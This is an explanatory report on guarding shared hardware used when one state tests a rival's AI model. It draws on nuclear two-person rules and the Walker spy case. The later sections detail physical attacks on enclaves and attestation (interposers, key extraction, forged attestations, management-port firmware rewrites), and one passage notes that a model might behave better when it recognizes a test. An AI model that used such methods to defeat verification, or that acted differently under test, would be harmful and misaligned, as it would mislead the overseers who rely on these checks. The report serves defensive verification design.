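# Two-person rules for guarding shared AI evaluation hardware

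## Testing a rival's model on hardware neither state controls alone

A two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone can reach a protected item, each able to recognize a wrong act by the other. The United States applies such rules to its nuclear weapons. The same idea might protect the computers on which one state tests another state's AI model, but the two people present would serve rival governments instead of the same one.

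States might want these tests for much the same reason they once inspected each other's missiles. If two governments agree that no company may release a model able to help build a biological weapon, each will want more than the other's word that it is complying. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees an evaluation system built around closed American models as inseparable from the interests of the companies that own them. Washington, in turn, would find little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider can check.

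No jointly guarded test site is publicly known, and diplomacy is at an early stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Their presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that, as of mid-2026, neither government had a body with both the skill to evaluate the most advanced models and the authority to act on its findings.

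### Why neither side will use the other's machine

In this section, state A is the model owner, whose model is under test, and state B is the evaluator, which sets the tests. The model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights, which training produces, and anyone who has the weights has the model.

The simplest arrangement would be for state A to send state B a copy of its model. B could then run the model for any purpose, strip out its safety training and study how A's companies built it. A could not take the copy back. Few companies would agree to this with a competitor, let alone a hostile intelligence service.

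The other simple arrangement is for B to send questions to a machine that A runs and read the answers. Outside evaluators mostly work with AI companies this way today. Between rivals it fails, because B cannot tell whether the answers come from the model it meant to test or from a tamer one that A swapped in. Someone could also edit the answers before they reach B.

A would also see B's questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons why B would object. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain knowledge about them, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them without removing the dangerous ability.

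### Enclaves and attestation

Confidential computing, which is already sold commercially, partly solves this problem. It relies on enclaves and attestation. An enclave is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep data secret even from whoever operates the machine. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of what hardware and software is running. It signs with a private key stored inside it, known as the hardware root of trust, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature.

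A test between A and B would start, roughly, with both sides reading and approving the code that will run it. When the machine starts up, its chips produce attestations, which each side checks against the approved code. A sends the weights, encrypted so that only the attested enclave can open them, and B sends its tests the same way. A also gives B a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would be different if A changed them. The enclave then runs the tests and releases only the output both sides agreed to, perhaps a table of scores. If everything works, A never sees the tests, B never sees the weights, and B knows that the scores belong to the model A committed to.

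Parts of this already work. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a demonstration in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. He is much less comfortable using it for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand attacks by a great power. He writes that "it might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

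Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that physical access to the enclave might let a state extract sensitive data or add code that changes how the system behaves. They note that Nvidia did not intend the enclave on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Someone who can read the traffic between processor and memory may get at the weights, and someone who extracts a chip's signing key can produce valid-looking attestations for a machine that is running something else. Either state could therefore benefit from an hour alone with the hardware.

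### One rack for two weeks

In this example, the evaluation rack is a single cabinet holding 72 AI chips. This is a realistic size, because a large model needs many chips working together and Nvidia makes rack-sized machines with 72. State A's model runs on the rack under state B's tests for two weeks (336 hours) without a break. The site may be in A, in B or in a third state, and whoever runs the site is the host. Both A and B keep staff there.

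People will have to go near the rack during that time to install it and load the weights and tests. They will probably have to repair it too, since AI chips fail often and nobody wants to abandon a run on day nine over one dead part. When the run ends, A will want all traces of its weights erased before any component leaves the building. One way to do this is to fill the memory with random data and then spot-check that the data is there. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips this size and hours for its drives. Somebody has to watch the rack during those hours as well.

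Guarding the hardware is meant to prevent two harms. B, or someone acting for B, could steal the model's weights. A could falsify the results by changing the scores, swapping the model, or seeing the tests early and training for them. The host could do either, for itself or for an ally.

These harms call for somewhat different protection. If a guard finds a broken seal on day ten, B can throw out the scores and demand another run, though this would take time and cause considerable ill will, whereas A has no way to recover stolen weights. A large model's weights are hard to copy unnoticed, but if B has already intercepted the encrypted file on its way to the site, it only needs to smuggle out the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

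Evidence after the fact therefore protects A only so far as it deters B. Cankaya borrows the condition for this from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied what they call a covert adversary, one who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden. Deterrence works when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

The risk of being caught seems enough to deter a state from falsifying test scores, since it would lose the agreement and gain little. But state B could gain enormously by stealing the weights of state A's leading model, and the only penalty would be whatever A could impose. A therefore has reason to want barriers that prevent theft, while B might accept good records.

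A test can also mislead in ways that fall outside both harms. State A could submit one model and deploy another, or the model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Evaluators have to worry about these problems, but guarding the hardware can't prevent either one.

### The Oxford design: verify the building together

Harack and colleagues propose that the two rivals verify the hardware together and monitor it afterward. Their full scheme uses two data centers. In the first, on A's territory, A does its own computing while the hardware sends B a stream of commitments, which prevents A from later changing its account of what it computed. In the second, preferably in a neutral country, A supplies the underlying data to an enclave, where software checks the data against the commitments and runs B's tests on it. The evaluation rack is in effect a small part of this second data center.

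In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves the neutral site unless both states agree. Inspectors start with an intensive check of the building, wiring and machines against the declared design. They return for repairs, random checks and challenges raised by either side. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors, accelerometers and other sensors monitor the site for tampering without picking up what the chips are computing. The site can also have gateways that encrypt every output with one key from each state, so that neither state can read a copied file without the other.

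The choice of host matters because the host state could seize the site by force. Harack and colleagues compare the site to an embassy, which the owning state defends but the surrounding state could always take. They suggest using a neutral host, and also that each rival might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device on the site without asking the other. That would protect A's weights in a raid, but it would also let either state end a test it did not like, a drawback both would presumably have to accept.

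The Oxford group acknowledges that no existing system is known to do everything the scheme requires. A neutral data center also faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, although the group thinks construction could plausibly start right away. Cutting the site off from all networks would help prevent theft but make the site harder to monitor, because the monitoring data has to get out.

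The chips are also hard to verify. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical either, so taking one apart shows little about the one running the test. If China and the United States ran their test inside an enclave on an Nvidia processor, China would have to trust the processor without being able to check it.

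### The MIRI design: no shared chips

Cankaya prefers a design that doesn't require chips both rivals trust. A brings a machine it trusts, B brings another and a third party brings one more, each with different hardware and software from different suppliers. The machines sit together behind an air gap, with only a few controlled links to outside networks. Optical splitters copy every input to all of them. Each machine computes the result separately, and a result leaves the enclosure only if the outputs match. Both states receive identical copies of whatever leaves.

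The parts both sides have to trust are simple. A basic optical splitter, for example, is just strands of glass fiber fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

B does not have to trust the fast AI chips in its own cluster. A small, simple computer sends them the inputs, withholds the answer that A claimed, and compares the results when the chips have finished. A rigged chip cannot copy A's answer, so it can match it only by doing the calculation.

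Redoing every calculation would be expensive, so B checks a random sample. If a fraction *p* of A's records is false and B checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one record in a hundred is false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record. If one in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 26 percent. These figures assume that a check never misses a false record it lands on. Sampling works quite well for a long series of test questions, because A would usually have to falsify many answers to change the overall result. It works less well for B if the whole verdict depends on two or three alarming answers, which B would presumably want to recheck individually.

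Cankaya intended the design for checking whether a state's data centers comply with an AI agreement, which is a bigger job than a single test. The auditing machines would sit on the premises of the state being checked. Applying the design to the two-week run is an inference, but it seems a fair one because the auditing part may be as small as three server racks, and Cankaya notes that a place that small is far easier to guard with extreme caution than a whole data center.

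That caution would be necessary because B's own programmable machine now sits inside the enclosure and works directly on A's weights. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. To keep its weights secret, A now relies heavily on walls, cables and guards instead of a foreign chip.

For this reason Cankaya holds that physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or vetted guards will be necessary for the foreseeable future. Tamper-evident seals help, but Cankaya doubts that they or similar devices will give full assurance against a highly capable state any time soon, if ever. B might also try to recruit the inspectors, so Cankaya says A may insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

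That is already close to a two-person rule, but neither design develops it very far. Harack and colleagues want an inspector present when technicians replace a chip, but they leave the resulting loss of efficiency to further work. Cankaya leaves the details of secure installation for later. Someone still has to decide who holds the keys to the cabinet and what B's guard should do when A's technician reaches for a cable.

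## What the nuclear two-person rules require

American nuclear agencies have detailed written two-person rules, which even specify how many feet a lone person must keep from an opened bomb. The Department of Energy writes the rules for the plants where its contractors assemble and take apart weapons. The Department of Defense writes them for weapons in military custody, and the Air Force adds its own for its missiles and bombers. All of these rules cover one state's weapons, handled by people that state chose, so any application of them to an evaluation rack is an inference.

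### Two people who can spot a wrong act

The basic military rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended in 2021), requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with certain components that each service designates. Both must understand the safety and security requirements for the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure, so an armed guard who doesn't understand the technician's work would not count as the second person. Outside an emergency, only a specific safety rule for that weapon system can allow an exception.

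Anyone with physical access to a weapon also needs certification under a personnel reliability program. Crews may use only certified procedures, equipment, software and facilities, which gives the second person a standard to check the work against. Any step outside the approved procedure is unauthorized, even if it looks harmless.

The department also wants as few people on the job as the work allows. It gives no reason, but each extra person is another to vet and watch. Keeping the number down would be harder at a shared site, because each state might want its own guard, technician and interpreter beside the rack, and neither would want to be outnumbered.

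The department counts these rules among its "positive measures", a term that covers all its procedures, physical safeguards and design features. It concedes that these measures provide acceptable rather than absolute assurance, so it layers them to make a single failure less likely to cause an unwanted event. A companion directive, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), defines "prevent" as only minimizing the possibility of such an event.

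The U.S. Air Force has also weakened its stated aim. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sought to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" a wrong act on a weapon. Its replacement, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), seeks to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. A single owner can decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, but States A and B would have to agree on it, and A would probably want the stricter standard.

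### Zone coverage and person-to-person coverage

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) gives the most detailed rules about where the two people stand. The department's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2015) cancelled that manual, but the current order, *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), dated 5 August, keeps its two-person chapter almost unchanged.

Under this order, a two-person team must be in the area whenever the weapon lacks the protection of a dual lock or another security system that the department's safety group has evaluated. Each member of the team must:

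- hold certification in the Human Reliability Program, the department's vetting scheme;
- have authorization to enter the area;
- have technical knowledge of the task;
- know the safety and security requirements that apply;
- be in a position to detect a wrong act and take appropriate action.

The last condition involves being able to intervene as well as see. A guard who can only watch through a window can detect a wrong act but can't do much about it.

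A team that meets these five conditions provides zone coverage, the ordinary level. Zone coverage is enough when a closed container or a cover keeps a lone person from getting immediate access to the weapon.

Person-to-person coverage is stricter. It applies when a mistake or a deliberate act could do the most damage, such as when conventional high explosive is exposed, when someone could reach the detonator cables, or during electrical tests on the weapon's circuits. When workers assemble a weapon with conventional explosive, this coverage begins when one of them opens the explosive's container. It ends once the weapon would need particular signals or physical conditions to go off. Disassembly follows the reverse order.

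During this kind of work, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon. Both team members have to stay close, watch every operation and take responsibility for it. Someone reads each step aloud from the procedure, the workers then carry it out, and someone then records that they have finished. One of the pair may read only if both can move away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise, a third person has to read. The order doesn't give a reason for this, but a person reading the procedure isn't watching their partner's work.

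When work pauses, the pair may step back as long as they can see anyone who approaches. If the weapon is in a condition that the written procedure doesn't cover, they must make it safe and stop work. They may resume only after the weapon's design agency has issued a new instruction and a certified specialist has reviewed it.

The department also guards the test equipment. Someone who can alter a tester may be able to tamper with a weapon without being alone with it. The 2009 manual required person-to-person coverage when anyone opened or calibrated a tester that connects to a weapon's circuits. A fully assembled tester needed zone coverage, a dual lock or another approved security system.

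This division could apply fairly directly to an evaluation rack. Zone coverage might be enough while the cabinet is shut and locked, with person-to-person coverage from the moment anyone opens the door. Diagnostic laptops and spare boards would need similar protection. The comparison is imperfect because a weapon in a closed container is inactive, whereas a closed rack keeps running the model and moving its weights.

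### Locks in place of people

A dual lock can replace the team because nobody can open it alone. The Department of Energy doesn't specify in its order how to build one, but the U.S. Air Force gives details for storing critical components, the certified parts it puts under two-person protection.

One approved method lets locks replace two people on the spot if an alarm brings in someone from elsewhere. It uses a reinforced concrete vault or a storage container inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance has either two padlocks that no individual can open alone or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors cover any opening larger than 96 square inches (about 25 centimeters square). The detectors report to a remote post that is always staffed, and the alarm circuit must reveal tampering.

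The Air Force also lets one qualified person watch a door alone during certain maintenance at missile launch control centers. Crews must first remove all critical components from the center, and two combination locks must secure the entrance. No one on the maintenance team may know both combinations.

In one version of this arrangement, the lone watcher knows one of the combinations and so has plenty of time to work on the other lock. The maintenance team therefore adds a numbered wire seal to its own side of the door and checks the number with someone off site when applying and breaking the seal. The team receives its seals daily and may not keep spares at the site, where the watcher could take one. In the other version, the watcher knows neither combination, and the Air Force doesn't require the seal.

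A Minuteman missile crew is a clear example of dual control. The launch control center has a safe with two locks, and each of the two officers can open only one. The safe holds sealed authenticators, which are envelopes containing codes that the crew checks against the code in a launch order. If the codes match, each officer inserts a launch key and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another control center must do the same before the missiles launch. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on the older Titan II missile, whose launch switches were also too far apart for one person to reach both.

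*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to businesses protecting money and valuables. Pedersen distinguishes engineered controls, such as a vault that needs two combinations, from human ones, which depend on people following a procedure. Launch keys are mostly an engineered control, so a partner who does nothing blocks the launch. Maintenance teams rely mostly on human control, so one member's wrong act goes ahead if the other does nothing.

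Rivals should rely on locks where they can, because a lock works even if neither guard is paying attention. But locks only help when nobody needs to get inside.

### Violations and emergencies

The U.S. Air Force considers the rule violated if a lone person in a no-lone zone had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component, even if they touched nothing. Anyone who detects such an opportunity must report it.

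A brief lapse is not a violation if it gives nobody that opportunity. Teammates may lose sight of each other for a moment if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. Someone may use a toilet inside the no-lone zone unobserved if at least two others remain on watch and know where the person is and why, and if nothing in the compartment gives access to the weapon.

This standard is sensible, but it assumes the Air Force knows what a person could do to a weapon in thirty seconds. At an evaluation rack, it would depend on how quickly an attacker can do harm and from what distance.

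The team must immediately try to stop any wrong act, and must keep the rule in force until authorized people relieve the team or the team has secured the weapon. The people who control entry to the zone can't serve as partners for anyone inside it. A visitor who doesn't qualify for a team may enter only for a specific task and with a two-person team as escort, so a visit by one outside repairer puts at least three people in the zone.

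Crews may set the two-person concept aside in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the security of the weapon. War exercises don't count as emergencies. The crew's unit has to report the event to the local weapons safety office. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense doesn't allow anyone to hand a weapon to foreign forces or use it without a valid order.

The emergency exception would probably cause trouble at a shared site. If smoke appears near the rack, B's guard may think there is a fire while A's guard suspects a pretext. American crews, by contrast, can act first and explain themselves later to a safety office that both members accept.

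### Vetting, and the bar on people who know too much

The Departments of Defense and Energy each run a vetting program for people who work near nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's program screens for reliability and for physical and mental suitability. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), a report by the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, describes the military program at the time. A commander or supervisor reviewed a person's records, certified the person as fit for the job and then kept watching for signs of trouble. The commission thought this had worked well and recommended a looser version for other sensitive posts.

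The reason for involving supervisors was that in nearly every recent espionage case, a supervisor had known about conduct that might have exposed the spy if anyone had recognized and reported it. Background checks by strangers had missed things that coworkers could see.

The Air Force adds a rule about newcomers. Two people who have only interim certification may not form a team together.

The Department of Defense also excludes people because of what they know, barring anyone with Sigma 14 access from a two-person team that could get at a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is a Department of Energy category of sensitive information about how someone might deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. It includes ways around safeguards such as permissive action links, devices that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

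The directive contains no explanation, but the logic seems fairly clear. Someone who has studied the bypasses may know one that a partner who hasn't would mistake for routine maintenance. Two such experts could watch each other competently, but they would also have everything they needed to carry out a bypass together.

A team member has to understand the task well enough to catch a wrong act, but must not have studied the most dangerous ones in detail. These requirements are in some tension. The department seems to have decided that competent technicians working from an approved procedure can catch enough wrong acts without that detailed knowledge.

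To enforce the bar, a senior Pentagon official tells the services when any of their people receive Sigma 14 access, and the services record a limit on the jobs those people may hold. The Air Force separately bars anyone whose file carries Assignment Limitation Code "M" and refers readers to its instruction on unauthorized-launch studies for an explanation.

At an evaluation rack, the equivalent experts would be people who have worked on breaking enclaves or extracting keys from chips. Each state would want to keep the other's specialists away from the rack, but would be tempted to send one of its own because they would be the best at catching an attack. The American bar works because one government knows who has seen the secrets, but neither A nor B is likely to give the other a list of its specialists.

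### Cryptographic keys and the Walker case

The contents of an evaluation rack are more like cryptographic keys than like a warhead, because a spy can copy them without taking the original.

The Navy calls its rule two-person integrity. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, two authorized people must be present the whole time anyone handles keying material. The containers that store it need two combination locks, and the cryptographic equipment needs two locking devices and a physical barrier. No one person may have sole possession of the material or hold everything needed to open a container or the equipment. The rule also covers the equipment's maintenance manuals.

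According to the U.S. Navy's key management manual, *EKMS-1E* (2017), the sealed authenticators that launch crews use come under a separate rule issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The manual includes a warning that people who depart from its procedures could be prosecuted under the espionage laws.

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, carried out the best-known theft of such keys. He sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. His ring, which included his brother, son and a friend, lasted until the FBI arrested its members in 1985. Major Laura Heath asked in a 2001 thesis why the Navy's system had been "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor, acting alone". Schneier (2009) reprinted the thesis abstract in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*.

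The Navy and the Pentagon tightened security after the arrests. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported that the Navy's first response included strictly enforcing an existing rule that two people be present when anyone destroys secret documents. Evidently, people had been ignoring the rule. By January 1986 the Navy had also replaced about half of its roughly 1,250 custodians of classified communications manuals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The Navy called this a precaution.

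The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, which the defense secretary set up after the arrests, went further in November 1985. It recommended that, as a general policy, nobody work alone where Top Secret material is used or stored. It suggested several ways to control the copying of classified documents, including requiring two people at the copier. It also wanted to revive special controls on access to cryptographic material. The Pentagon had dropped an earlier version in 1975, when the program covered hundreds of thousands of people and officials thought the benefits didn't justify the paperwork.

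It is harder to show that two-person integrity for keys dates from the Walker case. A list of directives on the website STIG Viewer includes a national instruction called "Control of Top Secret Keying Material", dated May 1989, but the title and date aren't enough to show what it changed. The most direct evidence is a comment by a Navy veteran on a blog post by Schneier (2005). The veteran recalled that two-person control of cryptographic material came in after Walker's arrest. This fits the timing of the other reforms, and the rule probably did become stricter because of Walker, but one person's memory is weak evidence.

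The useful part of the Navy's rule for an evaluation rack is its ban on sole possession. The ban would apply to the key that decrypts A's weights, so two people would have to watch that key from its creation until they had destroyed every copy.

### Both people answer to one government

All of these rules assume that the two people serve the same state, which vets them, approves the procedure they follow and can send them to prison. In the US Air Force, a commander authorizes each team member and a supervisor verifies that the person qualifies. Team members report deviations to a supervisor. Under the Air Force instruction of 2013, service members who broke the two-person rules also broke military law. The 1985 commission wanted only US citizens to have access to large quantities of cryptographic material. The Air Force lets foreign nationals join teams at allied bases, but their own government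 must vet them to an equivalent standard and the United States keeps custody of the weapons.

The president, at the top of this chain, has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and no two-person rule applies to that decision. The rules protect a government from one of its own people acting alone, but they don't protect anyone from the government itself.

The governments are the main suspects in any tampering with an evaluation rack. If government B's guard slips an extra circuit board into the cabinet, B most likely ordered it. B may well have certified that guard as highly reliable, which would be true from B's point of view.

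The physical parts of the rules should carry over to shared AI hardware better than the vetting does. A safe with two locks works just as well, and possibly better, when the people who hold the combinations distrust each other. Reading each step aloud is useful no matter who employs the listener.

A team also needs a shared idea of what counts as a wrong act, and someone to settle disagreements. If two American technicians can't agree on whether a step is in the procedure, they can stop and call a supervisor they both have to obey. The guards from A and B have no common supervisor, so their governments would have to decide in advance who may halt the work, who rules on the dispute and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

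## Physical attacks on an AI server and the access each one needs

The Air Force counts the mere opportunity to tamper as a violation. To apply that standard to an evaluation rack, states A and B would need to know what one person can do there in a few minutes. A guard can see how long someone stays at the machine, which tools they bring, whether they open a server or switch it off, whether they come back later, and what they leave behind, but can't see a key leaking out of a chip.

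The most relevant attacks are WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which academic teams disclosed in September and October 2025. All three defeat enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module (a removable strip of memory chips) and its slot, where it can read or alter the traffic between them.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

A server's main memory sits outside the processor, so anyone who can reach the wires between them can record what passes. Enclaves therefore encrypt data before it leaves the processor. The processor works in blocks of 16 bytes and mixes in a mask that depends on where in memory each block will go:

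C = E_K(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a

Here P is the data, C is the encrypted block, E_K is the cipher with secret key K, T_a is the mask for address a, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. The key and each address's mask stay the same from one write to the next, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted block crosses the wires twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) identifies it as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

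A repeated block doesn't reveal the data, but an eavesdropper who already knows some of the values can build a dictionary of their encrypted forms. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used such a dictionary to attack the step in which an Intel processor signs an attestation. The signing software first fills a table with values that anyone can calculate, then looks up entries in an order that depends on a secret number. The interposer records the encrypted form of each entry as the table fills. The attacker matches the later lookups against that record to recover the secret number a few bits at a time.

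The secret number is enough to work out the signing key. In the signature scheme Intel uses, the processor picks a fresh secret number k for each signature, and anyone who learns k can compute the private key d:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The numbers r and s make up the signature, h is a hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

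Intel's early enclaves, built for personal computers, used stronger memory encryption, with a mask that changed with every write. But they protected only a few hundred megabytes. A server may need to protect a terabyte or more, and the stronger method slows a machine down badly at that scale. An Intel spokesman told the journalist Dan Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's statement that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix.

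Programmers can work around the problem by adding a changing counter to each piece of data before the processor encrypts it. TEE.fail suggests a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data, which would double the data's size. That might be acceptable for a few keys, but probably not for a whole model.

Better encryption would also leave the memory addresses exposed. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an eavesdropper could learn a program's detailed pattern of memory use from the unencrypted address signals alone. This would be a poor way to steal weights, but B might learn something about how A's model works.

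### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The WireTap attack, which only reads data, targeted Intel's SGX enclaves on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. The key let them forge attestations that passed Intel's standard check. They used one to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys.

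Battering RAM alters the traffic. A team that included researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, built an interposer for less than 50 euros, also for DDR4. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing. The processor controls which software may use which address, but it can't detect that a permitted address now leads to protected data.

Chip makers had already added a start-up check for aliases. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM gets past this check because the interposer creates the alias later, while the machine is running. A clean start-up report on day one of a two-week test would therefore not prove that the memory was free of interposers.

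TEE.fail extended the dictionary method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. It broke Intel's SGX and the newer TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. According to the Ritual essay, they then forged an attestation with nonsensical contents, and it passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

The attack also worked on SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from other software on the machine, but not the signals on the wires. The team extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library running inside a protected virtual machine.

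Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The saving matters a lot to hobbyists, but a state could always have afforded the more expensive version. Guards would care more about the equipment's size. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase. A state's engineers could probably make it smaller.

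The equipment monitors only one memory channel, while Intel's DDR5 enclaves need at least 16. The team had to modify the server's operating system to put the data they wanted on the module they were monitoring. An attacker at an evaluation rack would therefore need control of the operating system as well as access to the inside of a server.

Attestation might not reveal that control. Engineers design enclaves to run safely under a hostile operating system, so the signed statement normally covers only the software inside the enclave. A and B would have to inspect the system around it separately.

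One channel is a poor route for copying a large model, but it is enough to steal a key. Chuang and colleagues took a private key belonging to Secret Network directly from an enclave, without using the stolen attestation key. The key that decrypts A's weights would be a similar target.

These demonstrations all used Intel or AMD processors with plug-in memory modules. Nvidia's 72-chip racks use Nvidia's own processors, so applying the results to those racks is an inference.

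### Three minutes or fifteen

Published accounts disagree on how long TEE.fail takes. Goodin calls it a "three-minute attack", while the Ritual essay puts it at about 15 minutes. Schneier (2025) also gives three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but he only repeats Goodin's text.

Neither Goodin nor the essay explains what the figure covers, and Chuang and colleagues give no timings in their summary of the attack. The essay compares its 15 minutes with WireTap's 45, which it presents as the time the researchers took to get a key. Fifteen minutes may therefore be the time from start to finish, and three minutes might cover only the recording or only the work at the machine, but this is a guess. Presumably both figures leave out the preparation, such as working out which addresses belong to which module.

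Guards should plan for an attack that takes three minutes, but someone might fit a small interposer and close the server in less time. The interposer could then record while the server sits in a locked, guarded cabinet.

An attacker can't safely remove a memory module from an ordinary server while it runs, so fitting an interposer requires switching the server off and opening it. Doing this during a test would interrupt the calculation and show up in the logs, making the restart hard to hide. During installation or repair, however, the server is already off and open, and someone has a good reason to be handling its parts.

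The attacker also has to remove the interposer, unless they are willing to let an inspector find it. According to Goodin, they don't need to reconnect it after getting the key. The key stays useful until someone replaces or revokes it. Finding nothing in the rack on day fourteen therefore doesn't rule out that an interposer was there on day two.

### From the processor's key to the AI chips

A data-center AI chip keeps its working memory inside its own package, so there is no slot for an interposer. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) lists integrated memory as one of two thorough remedies for attacks on memory, along with stronger encryption, but the owner can't expand integrated memory. The attacks of 2025 reach the AI chips through the ordinary processor that controls them.

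A user of a confidential AI server checks two attestations. The processor's attestation shows that approved software is running in a protected virtual machine. The AI chip's attestation shows that it is a genuine Nvidia chip with its protections switched on. Goodin explains that the chip's attestation doesn't identify which virtual machine the chip is serving. The user therefore relies on the approved software to make sure that the chip is attached to the protected virtual machine.

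An attacker who can forge the processor's attestation doesn't need to run the approved software. The attacker can get a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer, pass it along, and run the model with no protection. Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and reported that they didn't need to own an Nvidia chip.

Either state could exploit a forged attestation. If B could forge one, A might mistake a machine that B could read for the agreed enclave and send its encrypted weights there. If A could forge one, it could run a program that made up the scores while B saw an attestation for the approved test code.

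The stolen key doesn't have to come from the evaluation rack, either. Chuang and colleagues found that they could use an extracted Intel key to sign false attestations on any processor. B could buy a server, take as long as it liked to extract the key in its own laboratory, and then try to divert A's weights to a machine of its choice without the guards at the rack seeing anything unusual.

A and B can block this by accepting attestations only from processors that both have recorded at the site. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties its signing key to that identifier. Sakurai argues that a key stolen from a different machine would then fail the check. The attacker would instead need the key of a processor in the rack itself, which makes the guards useful again.

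### Swapped parts and added devices

An attacker can also tamper with a part before anyone installs it. The BadRAM attack alters the small chip that records a memory module's capacity. The chip then lists twice the real capacity, and the extra addresses lead to memory already in use. The equipment costs about $10, and the attacker needs access to the module only once.

Intel and AMD now check for this when a machine starts. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, an introduction to AMD's system by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), AMD's attestations also record that the check has finished. The check should catch a module like the one in BadRAM, but not necessarily one with a Battering RAM interposer's circuitry built in.

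Two guards can prevent anyone from installing an unrequested part, but they can't tell by looking whether a requested replacement has been altered. The technician who installs it may not know either.

An attacker can plug a device into a port or add one to a cable without interrupting the run, which makes this easier to hide than opening a server. AMD designed its system to treat everything outside the processor package as untrusted, including memory and devices in the expansion slots. A device on a network cable should therefore capture only encrypted data, provided the software in the enclave encrypts what it sends out. Model data also moves between the AI chips in a large rack, so both states would have to confirm that the hardware encrypts those links. A tap on an unencrypted link could expose A's model directly.

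The management port probably deserves more of a guard's attention than any other port. Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine and replace its firmware (its built-in, low-level software) remotely. Shen and Qin used one to rewrite firmware in their attack on an AMD processor. Someone who connected a laptop to the management port might be able to do the same without opening the server. A watchful partner could stop them, but only if the partner knew which of a few dozen similar sockets was the management port.

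### Voltage glitching and laboratory work

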